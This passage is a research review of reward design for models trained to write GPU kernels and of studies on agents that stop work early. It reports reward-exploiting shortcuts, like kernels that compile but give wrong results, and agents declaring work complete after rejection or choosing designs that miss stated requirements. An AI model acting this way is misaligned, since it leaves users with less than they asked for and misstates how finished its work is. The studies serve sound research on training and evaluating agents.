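Liu and colleagues observed a plateau under a reward that rose with speed until the code ran 3 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. They trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programming, and allowed up to three turns per attempt. Before reinforcement learning, the models imitated about 8,000 conversations in which a stronger model, such as GPT-5, wrote and revised kernels.

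On Level 2 tasks, the number of the 8B model's kernels that matched PyTorch's speed kept rising, but the number that reached a speedup of 1.2 soon levelled off. Raising a kernel's speedup from 1 to 1.2 would have earned the model another 0.2 points, so it had some incentive to improve.

The cause they identified, lazy optimization, is easiest to see in the share of a program's GPU time used by the model's own kernels. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation and left everything else to PyTorch. That kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time, so improving it has almost no effect on the total, whereas a speedup of 1.2 requires cutting the original runtime by a sixth. In a better solution to another task, the model fused most of the operations, and its own kernels accounted for 86.15% of the GPU time.

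*AutoTriton* (2025), an earlier model rewarded only for correctness, had a similar problem. The table gives Liu and colleagues' Level 2 results. Its last column shows how many of the kernels that at least matched PyTorch's speed also reached 1.2 times that speed.

| Model | Speedup of at least 1 | At least 1.2 | At least 1.5 | Share of the first column that reached 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 30.6% | 9.2% | 2.6% | 30% |
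| 8B model after imitation only | 8.8% | 5.6% | 1.8% | 64% |
| 8B model, final version | 46.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% | 43% |
| 14B model, final version | 49.2% | 25.6% | 7.4% | 52% |

AutoTriton's reward did not favor fast correct kernels over slow ones, which is consistent with its low share in the last column. Its training data also differed, so the reward may not be the only reason. Reinforcement learning improved the 8B model at every threshold, but about 60% of the additional kernels had speedups between 1 and 1.2.

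Liu and colleagues first suspected that unstable training had caused the plateau. They used one program to generate answers and another to update the model, and the two computed slightly different probabilities for the same text. To reduce this mismatch, they discarded any answer if the average ratio between the probabilities differed from 1 by more than 0.1%. Training became more stable, but the share of kernels that reached 1.2 still levelled off at about the same value.

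They then changed the reward. The new version adds the share of GPU time that the model's own kernels account for:

$$\text{reward} = 1 + \min(\text{speedup},\,3) + \frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}}.$$

As before, an incorrect kernel earns 0. The summation kernel gets a bonus of about 0.0001, while the fused solution gets 0.86.

A slower kernel earns a larger bonus because it takes up more of the total time, but below the cap, the loss in speedup outweighs the gain in bonus. Suppose a program takes 10 milliseconds, and the model rewrites an operation that takes 4 of them. If the new kernel takes 2 milliseconds, the program has a speedup of 1.25 and a bonus of 0.25, for a reward of 2.50. A kernel that takes 3 milliseconds gets a larger bonus, 0.33, but its speedup is only 1.11 and its reward is 2.44.

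Above the cap, a slower kernel can earn a higher reward than a faster one. If the rewritten part originally took 9 of the 10 milliseconds, a kernel that takes 1 millisecond gives a speedup of 5 and a reward of 4.50, while one that takes 2 milliseconds gives a speedup of 3.33 and a reward of 4.67. This should rarely matter, since Liu and colleagues found that speedups above 3 were uncommon.

They also filtered the training data. The filter removed every kernel that accounted for 30% of the GPU time or less, kept every kernel that accounted for at least 40%, and kept those at 35% half the time. Together, the bonus and the filter raised the share of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2 well above the earlier plateau. A version with a hard cut-off at 30% did worse than the gradual filter but better than training with neither the bonus nor the filter.

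This is good evidence that the training signal contributed to the plateau. But the reward for speed had the same slope and cap before and after the change. The improvement came from rewarding the model for working on the slow parts of the program, which it had been avoiding.

The model's limited ability also played a part. Even the better solution left one operation, a convolution, to PyTorch. The model had tried to write its own version during training, but PyTorch uses a highly optimized library for convolutions, and a small model with little training data could not match it. Liu and colleagues describe this difficulty as one of the root causes of lazy optimization.

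### The same reward with more knowledge

If the model lacks the skill to write faster kernels, teaching it new techniques should help even without a change in the reward. *daVinci-kernel* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward with the profiling bonus and gives the model a library of optimization techniques. The model selects up to three techniques before each task, and after a successful attempt it can write up what worked as a new entry. The entry joins the library only if it leads to a speedup in a repeat test that is at least 1.2 and at least 1.2 times the speedup of the original attempt's first kernel.

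The table compares 8B models on Level 2.

| Training | Speedup of at least 1 | At least 1.2 | At least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the library | 44.8% | 22.1% | 7.9% |
| Without the library | 51.6% | 16.5% | 2.1% |
| Liu and colleagues' method, repeated | 26.8% | 9.4% | 2.0% |
| Liu and colleagues' method, original result | 46.0% | 20.0% | 1.5% |

Without the library, the model found some speedup more often but was much less likely to double the program's speed, which suggests that a lack of knowledge was limiting the larger gains. When Fu and colleagues repeated the earlier method with the 14B model, the share of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2 rose early in training, levelled off and then slowly declined. With the library, that share reached a higher peak and stayed higher.

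The third and fourth rows describe the same method, but the repeated run produced less than half as many kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2, which is a reason for caution. The library's advantage over the original result is only 2 percentage points at that threshold. At a speedup of 2, its advantage over both results is large.

Some of the trained 8B model's performance depended on the library. When Fu and colleagues tested it without library access, the share of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2 fell from 22.1% to 10.5%.

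### When an ambitious rewrite is worth the risk

Steps encouraged faster code than a continuous reward did. This can happen because a continuous reward always increases when a kernel gets faster, but the increase can be too small to justify the risk of breaking the program. The following example, which is not from the papers, compares how much risk each reward justifies.

Suppose a model can choose between a safe rewrite, which works 95% of the time but runs no faster than ordinary PyTorch, and an ambitious one, which runs faster but fails more often. As in the earlier table of rewards, torch.compile's version runs 1.5 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. For each speedup the ambitious rewrite might achieve over ordinary PyTorch, the table below gives the success rate above which it earns more reward on average than the safe one.

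| Reward for a correct kernel | If it reaches 1.6 | If it reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95% | 95% |
| Dai and colleagues' milestones | 48% | 48% |
| Dai and colleagues' ratio to torch.compile | 77% | 43% |
| Liu and colleagues' original reward: 1 + speedup, capped at 3 | 73% | 48% |
| Baronio and colleagues' reward: 0.3 + speedup | 65% | 29% |
| AMDKernelVault's capped logarithmic reward | 81% | 38% |

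The ambitious rewrite's speedup of 1.6 is just enough to earn the top milestone, so the rewrite is worth attempting under the milestone reward if its chance of success is at least 48%. Under the ratio reward, the chance must be at least 77%. If a rewrite would quadruple the speed, slightly more risk is worth taking under the ratio reward than under the milestones, and the most under the uncapped reward of Baronio and colleagues.

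By the same calculation, lazy optimization looks like a sensible response to the original reward. The safe rewrite earns 2 points when it works. A rewrite with a speedup of 1.2 earns 2.2 points, so it has to work at least 86% of the time to be worth trying. A continuous reward can thus jump when the code is correct and then rise only slowly with speed, and a model trained on it may end up writing correct code that is only slightly faster. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often ambitious rewrites failed, so the calculation can't establish that this is why their model stalled.

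The advantage of the milestones depends on where they are set, because the top one encourages a risky rewrite only if that rewrite has a realistic chance of reaching it. On Level 2, 23.5% of the kernels from Liu and colleagues' 14B model at least matched torch.compile's speed, but only 1.9% reached a speedup of 1.2 over it. Their smaller models would probably have earned the top milestone much less often than Dai and colleagues' model, and a higher threshold could have left them with almost no successes to learn from.

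### Making failure less costly

A model can also risk more ambitious rewrites if it has a chance to repair them. Baronio and colleagues scored kernels in the same way in two training runs, one with a single turn per attempt and one with four. A failed kernel received no reward in the single-turn run, which levelled off early, but in the four-turn run it could still be rewarded for later kernels that built on it.

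They tested both models on 100 tasks, with 16 attempts of eight turns each. Counting the best attempt on each task, both models produced correct kernels on 82% of tasks and matched PyTorch's speed on 43%. But the model from the four-turn run reached a speedup of at least 1.5 on 20% of tasks, compared with 16% for the other, and its average speedup was 1.10, compared with 0.85. The extra training turns therefore helped mainly with larger gains, even though the researchers scored kernels the same way in both runs. The difference was smaller for a typical attempt, with 6% and 4% reaching a speedup of at least 1.5.

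*CUDA-L1* (2025) also trained a model with speedup as its reward, and compared several versions of each kernel. Its results are harder to use as evidence about reward shape because, as Dai and colleagues point out, it trained and tested the model on the same KernelBench tasks. A high score could therefore reflect solutions the model had learned for those tasks.

### Low milestones and high caps

Researchers can also reward a milestone short of correctness, such as producing a kernel that compiles. When Baronio and colleagues tried this, their model began to produce kernels that compiled but did not necessarily give correct results. The approach worked better in *AMDKernelVault*, which trained an 8B model to write kernels for AMD's GPUs. It gives 0.4 points for compiling, another 1.0 for correctness and up to 1.5 for speed.

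The difference may come from the models' initial success rates. *AMDKernelVault* reports a typical initial rate of about 6%. At that rate, with a pass-or-fail reward and groups of eight attempts, about 61% of groups would contain only failures and produce zero advantages. Points for compiling make the rewards differ within many of those groups. A stronger model has more correct kernels to learn from, so it benefits less from these points, which can interfere with its training.

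The speed reward in *AMDKernelVault* is almost flat for small speedups and steeper for larger ones, so the model has little reason to attempt a modest improvement but a strong reason to attempt a large one. This is why the table of risks lists two values for this reward.

On one set of 184 Triton tasks, reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks the model solved within three tries from 10.3% to 33.2%. The average speedup of its correct kernels rose from 1.19 to 1.46. The two averages cover different sets of kernels, so part of the increase could come from the additional tasks the trained model solved.

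The reward stops increasing at a speedup of 4, but the model exceeded this cap in four of five worked examples, where the final speedups were 2.17, 4.22, 5.18, 6.79 and 9.13. The kernels with speedups of 5.18 and 9.13 both earned the maximum of 2.9 points. These are selected examples, and *AMDKernelVault* notes that typical speedups during training were well below the cap. It rates the effect of changing the cap as low, but gives no results for different caps. If few kernels reach the cap, raising it would make little difference.

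### How far the results conflict

The calculation above shows that a continuous reward does not always give a model a stronger incentive to improve than milestones do, so the plateau reported by Liu and colleagues does not contradict the milestones' success. The incentive depends on how much more reward the model receives for the faster kernels it is able to write, and how much it loses when they fail. A well-placed milestone can create a larger difference in reward than a continuous reward does, even though it adds nothing for progress beyond the milestone.

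The two experiments also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the reward.

| | Dai and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 230 billion | 8 and 14 billion |
| Turns per attempt in training | Up to 150 | Up to 3 |
| Baselines in the reward | Ordinary PyTorch and torch.compile | Ordinary PyTorch |
| Kernel counted in the main results | Fastest in each run | Kernel from the third turn |

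Which kernel is counted can change the results considerably. When Liu and colleagues gave their 14B model more turns at test time, 31.6% of its final kernels on Level 2 had a speedup of at least 1.2. Counting the best kernel from each attempt, rather than the final one, raised this to 47.8%. The main results of Dai and colleagues use this more generous count, and they also come from a larger model with many more chances to revise.

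Swapping the two models' rewards would help separate these influences. If the 8B model still stalled when trained on milestones, its ability or its three-turn limit would be the more likely cause. If the 230B model also stalled under the capped reward, despite its greater ability and 150 turns, the more likely cause would be the small gain in reward for each improvement in speed.

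## Observations of trained agents that stop early

Outside researchers cannot change the rewards used to train commercial models, and developers rarely publish them. Researchers can still give a trained agent an open-ended task and record when it stops, how good its result is at that point, and whether it could have done better.

### A hiring test with a hidden trick

One observation of a trained agent stopping early comes from a hiring test at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Tristan Hume, January 2026) describes the take-home test, which is for engineers who make programs run faster. Candidates receive a slow program for a simulated chip and have two hours to reduce the number of clock cycles it needs.

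Hume gave the test to a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The model removed the first bottlenecks, made the usual small improvements and met the passing threshold in under an hour. It then stopped after concluding that memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data to and from memory, prevented any further improvement.

Most human candidates reach the same conclusion, but the structure of the problem allows tricks that get around the limit. When Hume told the model the achievable cycle count, it thought for a while, found the trick and then made further improvements. By the end of the two hours, it had matched the best human result for that time limit.

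Hume also lists later scores, measured in cycles, where fewer is better. Some come from a test harness that lets a model use much more computation on the problem.

| Model and setting | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in the harness | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2 hours in the harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than 2 hours | 1,548 |
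| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

The casual session roughly matched the best human two-hour result, but the same model later needed 24% fewer cycles. Gains became harder to find with more time. Increasing the time in the harness from 2 to 11.5 hours cut the cycle count by only 6%.

### Contentment or a mistaken belief

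The model may have stopped because it had passed, or because it had concluded that no further improvement was possible. Hume gives only the second explanation, and several details support it. Skilled people also mistakenly conclude that they can't improve a result, and the model resumed work when it learned a better one was possible. Even an agent that always tries to lower the count has no reason to continue if it concludes that it has reached the minimum. Hume does not say whether the model had access to the passing threshold. If it didn't, meeting the threshold could not have been its reason for stopping.

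But the hint both corrected the model's belief and set a new, more demanding target, and a satisficing agent might have resumed work because of the new target. The model's explanation may also be incomplete. An agent inclined to stop after passing might accept a weak argument that nothing more can be done, even though it would have questioned that argument if it were still failing.

Moving the passing threshold would help to separate these explanations. Hume could set it at a count that candidates can reach only with the trick, and tell the model so. If the model still stopped at the memory limit, it would have failed the test, so passing could not be the reason it stopped. It would also be useful to tell the model that the memory limit can be avoided, but not give it a target number.

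The amount of thinking also matters. Claude Opus 4.5 made progress on a replacement problem about rearranging data but missed the most efficient solution. It found that solution when Hume reran the problem with a larger thinking budget.

### Quitting after a jump or a run of failures

Hume describes a single session, but in *Agentic Auto-Scheduling*, Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi (2025) observed similar decisions across 150 test programs, with 40 runs on each. In their system, a language model proposes changes to a program's loops, such as running them in parallel. A compiler checks that each change preserves the program's results and reports the new speed. The model can make any number of attempts, and it issues a command when it has nothing promising left to try. Most of the experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a low-cost Google model that has since had several successors.

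The instructions ask for the shortest possible running time and set no target, but the model often stopped early, either after one large speedup or after repeated failures. Merouani and colleagues attribute the first pattern to caution, since another change might slow the program down. However, the system always returns the fastest version found, so a slower version would not have affected the result. Stopping after repeated failures looks more like giving up than being satisfied with the result.

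When the model tries to quit, the system can ask it to keep exploring. The researchers compared the speedup at the model's first, second and later attempts to quit with the speedup after a full 30 iterations. The first few requests to continue improved the results, but the model matched the 30-iteration result only when it continued past its fifth attempt to quit. Further requests achieved little, because the model tended to quit again after about one more failure or a marginal gain. In 2% of cases, the model kept trying to end the conversation until it reached the length limit.

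The table shows how the average speedup over the original programs grew with more iterations and more runs, counting only the best run when there were several.

| Runs | Iterations per run | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.15 |
| 1 | 30 | 2.66 |
| 1 | 75 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 30 | 3.54 |
| 13 | 30 | 3.82 |

Five runs of 30 iterations did better than a single run of 75, but they used twice as many iterations in total. On some programs, separate runs ended in distinct clusters of speedups, so starting over could lead the model to a solution it had missed in an earlier conversation.

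### Time and money left unused

Agents also stop early on tasks that last for hours or days. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ten hours on one GPU to train a small language model to score as high as possible on a given benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two to three hours. The researchers also tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned that experiment because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour.

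Many runs by another model, Qwen3 Max, ended after 30 minutes to 3 hours without producing a valid trained model. Satisfaction with a good result cannot explain why the agent stopped in those runs, unless it misjudged what it had produced.

Rank and colleagues found that agents that worked longer tended to score higher. However, this compares different models, and a more capable model may both work longer and make better use of each hour. Varying the time limit for the same model is more informative. The scores of GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept rising as the limit increased to ten hours, whereas those of Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off at about five hours.

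They also varied how much reasoning two of the models did. The scores below are weighted averages over seven benchmarks, on which the untrained small models averaged 7.5%.

| Agent | Reasoning effort | Average time used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Low | 3 h 45 min | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Medium | 4 h 3 min | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | High | 5 h 29 min | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Medium | 53 min | 13.8% |
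| GPT-5.3 Codex | High | 1 h 39 min | 17.8% |

More reasoning made both agents work longer, but high effort improved only one agent's score. Rank and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 Codex Max did worse at high effort because it produced so much text that it had to condense its record of earlier work more often.

Some agents stop even after receiving feedback that their work is not good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers. For each paper, an agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use. One spent just over a third of the money and the other 41%, although both could check their spending at any time and the instructions encouraged them to use what was left. One agent declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after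 its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Kirgis and colleagues think the agents misjudge what they can do in a given time. The agents learn from data produced by people, but can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

Agents might stop early less often if they had better information about their budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) compared two agents that answered difficult questions by searching the web, both using Gemini 2.5 Pro. A standard agent's accuracy stayed at 30.7% for all budgets of 30 tool calls or more because it did not use the extra calls. An agent designed to take its budget into account improved from 29.8% with a budget of 3 calls to 37.4% with a budget of 200. The second agent also verified its answers in a separate step, so budget awareness may not explain the whole difference.

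A larger budget does little for an agent that would stop before using it up. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents tried to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable artifacts. The budget limit ended 21 of 60 runs before the agent chose to stop. Without that limit, some agents improved substantially, but most still fell short of what the underlying model could do directly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often marked its task complete early.

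### Asking an agent to continue

The simplest remedy for an early stop is to tell the agent to keep working. According to a note on the *PostTrainBench* leaderboard, quoted by Kirgis and colleagues, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue every time it stopped before the time ran out. Its score therefore reflects its performance with reminders and might have been lower without them.

Kirgis and colleagues automated such reminders when they repeated one of their research projects with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the agent stopped with budget left, a program restarted it and supplied a new review of its paper. The agent spent all but a few hundred dollars of its $3,000 on testing ideas, leaving the rest for writing. It ran out of money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. The extra work did not make up for its poor choice of experiments, and its paper had many of the same faults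 as the earlier ones. The model and the surrounding software were also different, so the reminders may not be the only reason it spent faster.

A fresh session can sometimes do better than a longer one. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents speed up slow software, includes a small pilot of this approach. After the first session stopped, a new one given a written summary of the work could find further speedups.

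A designer can also state in advance what the agent must achieve before it stops. Ju (2026), in *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, gave Codex and Claude Code such a persistent goal, with exact correctness tests, required measurements and acceptance criteria. The agents had to speed up a search routine used to track particles in physics experiments. In the main run, one version became 1.6 times as fast as the original, including the time spent moving data to and from the GPU. An independent second run did better still, so the agents' first result was not the best they could achieve.

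*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents often consider a design that meets a stated requirement, then choose one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. A satisficer in Simon's sense would at least meet the requirement. The paper's remedy gives the agent the role of an advisor to help it notice such choices. Removing that role lowered the pass rate by 6.2%, to the level of an agent without the remedy.

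Some benchmarks don't let the agent choose when to stop, so they can't show when it would have stopped by itself. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to propose new solutions until it has used up a fixed number of evaluations. The average quality of the best solution so far determines 70% of the score, and the quality of the final one determines 30%. An agent could still reduce its effort by proposing trivial variations, which would appear in its record as a period of little or no improvement.

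### Why an early stop does not identify the training reward

An observer who sees only the finished agent cannot tell which kind of training made it stop early. For example, a coding agent might stop as soon as its program passes the tests because its developer used a pass-or-fail reward, because the developer penalized long attempts, or because the agent learned from examples in which people hand over their work once it passes.

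Comparing agents from different developers does not isolate the effect of rewards, because the agents also differ in size, training data and instructions. Even a single model, with the same training, can perform very differently in different software. In tests by Rank and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own coding tool and 7.7% in an open-source alternative.

Experiments that change only the prompt can show that an agent stopped before reaching the limit of its ability. After first stopping, Claude Opus 4.5 found the trick when Hume gave it a hint, and Gemini 2.0 Flash found faster programs when asked to continue.

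Running Hume's test with stated passing thresholds of 1,900 and then 1,700 cycles would show whether the agent aims for the stated number. If it does, that behavior could come from training to follow instructions rather than from a threshold reward. Only the developer could find out which, by training copies of one model with different rewards.

A threshold is also a less natural explanation for stopping early when the task doesn't set one. Neither *PostTrainBench* nor the loop experiments set a passing score, so an agent that stopped because its result was good enough must have used its own standard.

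### When stopping is the right choice

Work done after an agent meets its target costs money and can break something that already works. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) studied agents that fix software bugs and write their own tests as they go. After its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands, mostly to run more tests, write new test scripts and clean up. This extra work made up 42% of the cost of those runs in the agent program mini-SWE-agent and 66% in SWE-agent.

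These agents kept working after the first sign of success. A test that an agent wrote itself can pass when the repair is wrong, so extra checks can make sense even under a pass-or-fail reward, like the safety margin in the earlier model of an agent with noisy results. The instructions for mini-SWE-agent also include testing unusual cases before finishing.

*Done, But Still Working* used recorded runs to estimate what an agent would lose by following a simple rule, such as stopping after the first passing test or after two passes on the same code. Stopping early reduced the share of faults repaired by 0.3 percentage points for mini-SWE-agent and 2.8 for SWE-agent. The loss was larger for SWE-agent because it changed its code after a passing test in 40% of the stopped runs, compared with 10% for mini-SWE-agent.

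The value of more work also depends on the task. In *VeRO* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to improve other agents with budgets from 2 to 32. Whatever the budget, the improved agents scored between 60% and 63% on a set of science questions and between 89.0% and 89.7% on mathematics problems. On simulated customer service for a shop, the score rose steadily with the budget, from 41.2% to 52.8%. Over longer runs, Claude drifted towards rewording prompts, its changes became less reliable, and it undid some of them.

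### Training a model when to stop

An agent that stops early saves money on attempts that would have failed, but it may abandon some that would have succeeded. *BAGEN* (2026) measures both effects. In an invented example, 100 attempts cost $1 each, and 60 of them would succeed. A stopping rule ends 36 attempts halfway through, 30 that would have failed and 6 that would have succeeded. The rule saves $18 and loses 6 solutions, so it is worthwhile only if each solution is worth less than $3.

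In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to decide when to stop. In their medical task, one model questions a simulated patient, and another decides after each answer whether to continue. When the second model decides to stop, a third makes a diagnosis from the conversation.

The researchers labelled a conversation as a good place to stop if the latest answer had raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50%. They then copied each of these conversations, replaced the final question and answer with a less useful pair that left the chance below 30%, and labelled the copy as a place to continue. Both versions had the same number of questions, so the model could not tell them apart by counting. GPT-4o then added a written reason for each decision.

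The untrained model rarely chose to stop, however much the patient had revealed. Ordinary training on randomly chosen examples made it more likely to stop as conversations got longer, regardless of their content. After training on the pairs, it stopped at better moments, and its diagnoses were more accurate than if every conversation had ended after the average number of questions. The advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which the training did not include. On competition mathematics, a model trained in a similar way was more accurate than the original while using fewer tokens.

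Liu, Qu and colleagues also tried adding reinforcement learning. The model received +1 for stopping when the chance of a correct diagnosis was at least 50% or continuing when it was lower, and −1 for the opposite choices. With this 50% threshold, the model earns more by stopping at 55% even if one more question would raise the chance to 90%. However, the extra training tended to make conversations longer, and in mathematics it made the reasoning slightly longer without improving the results.
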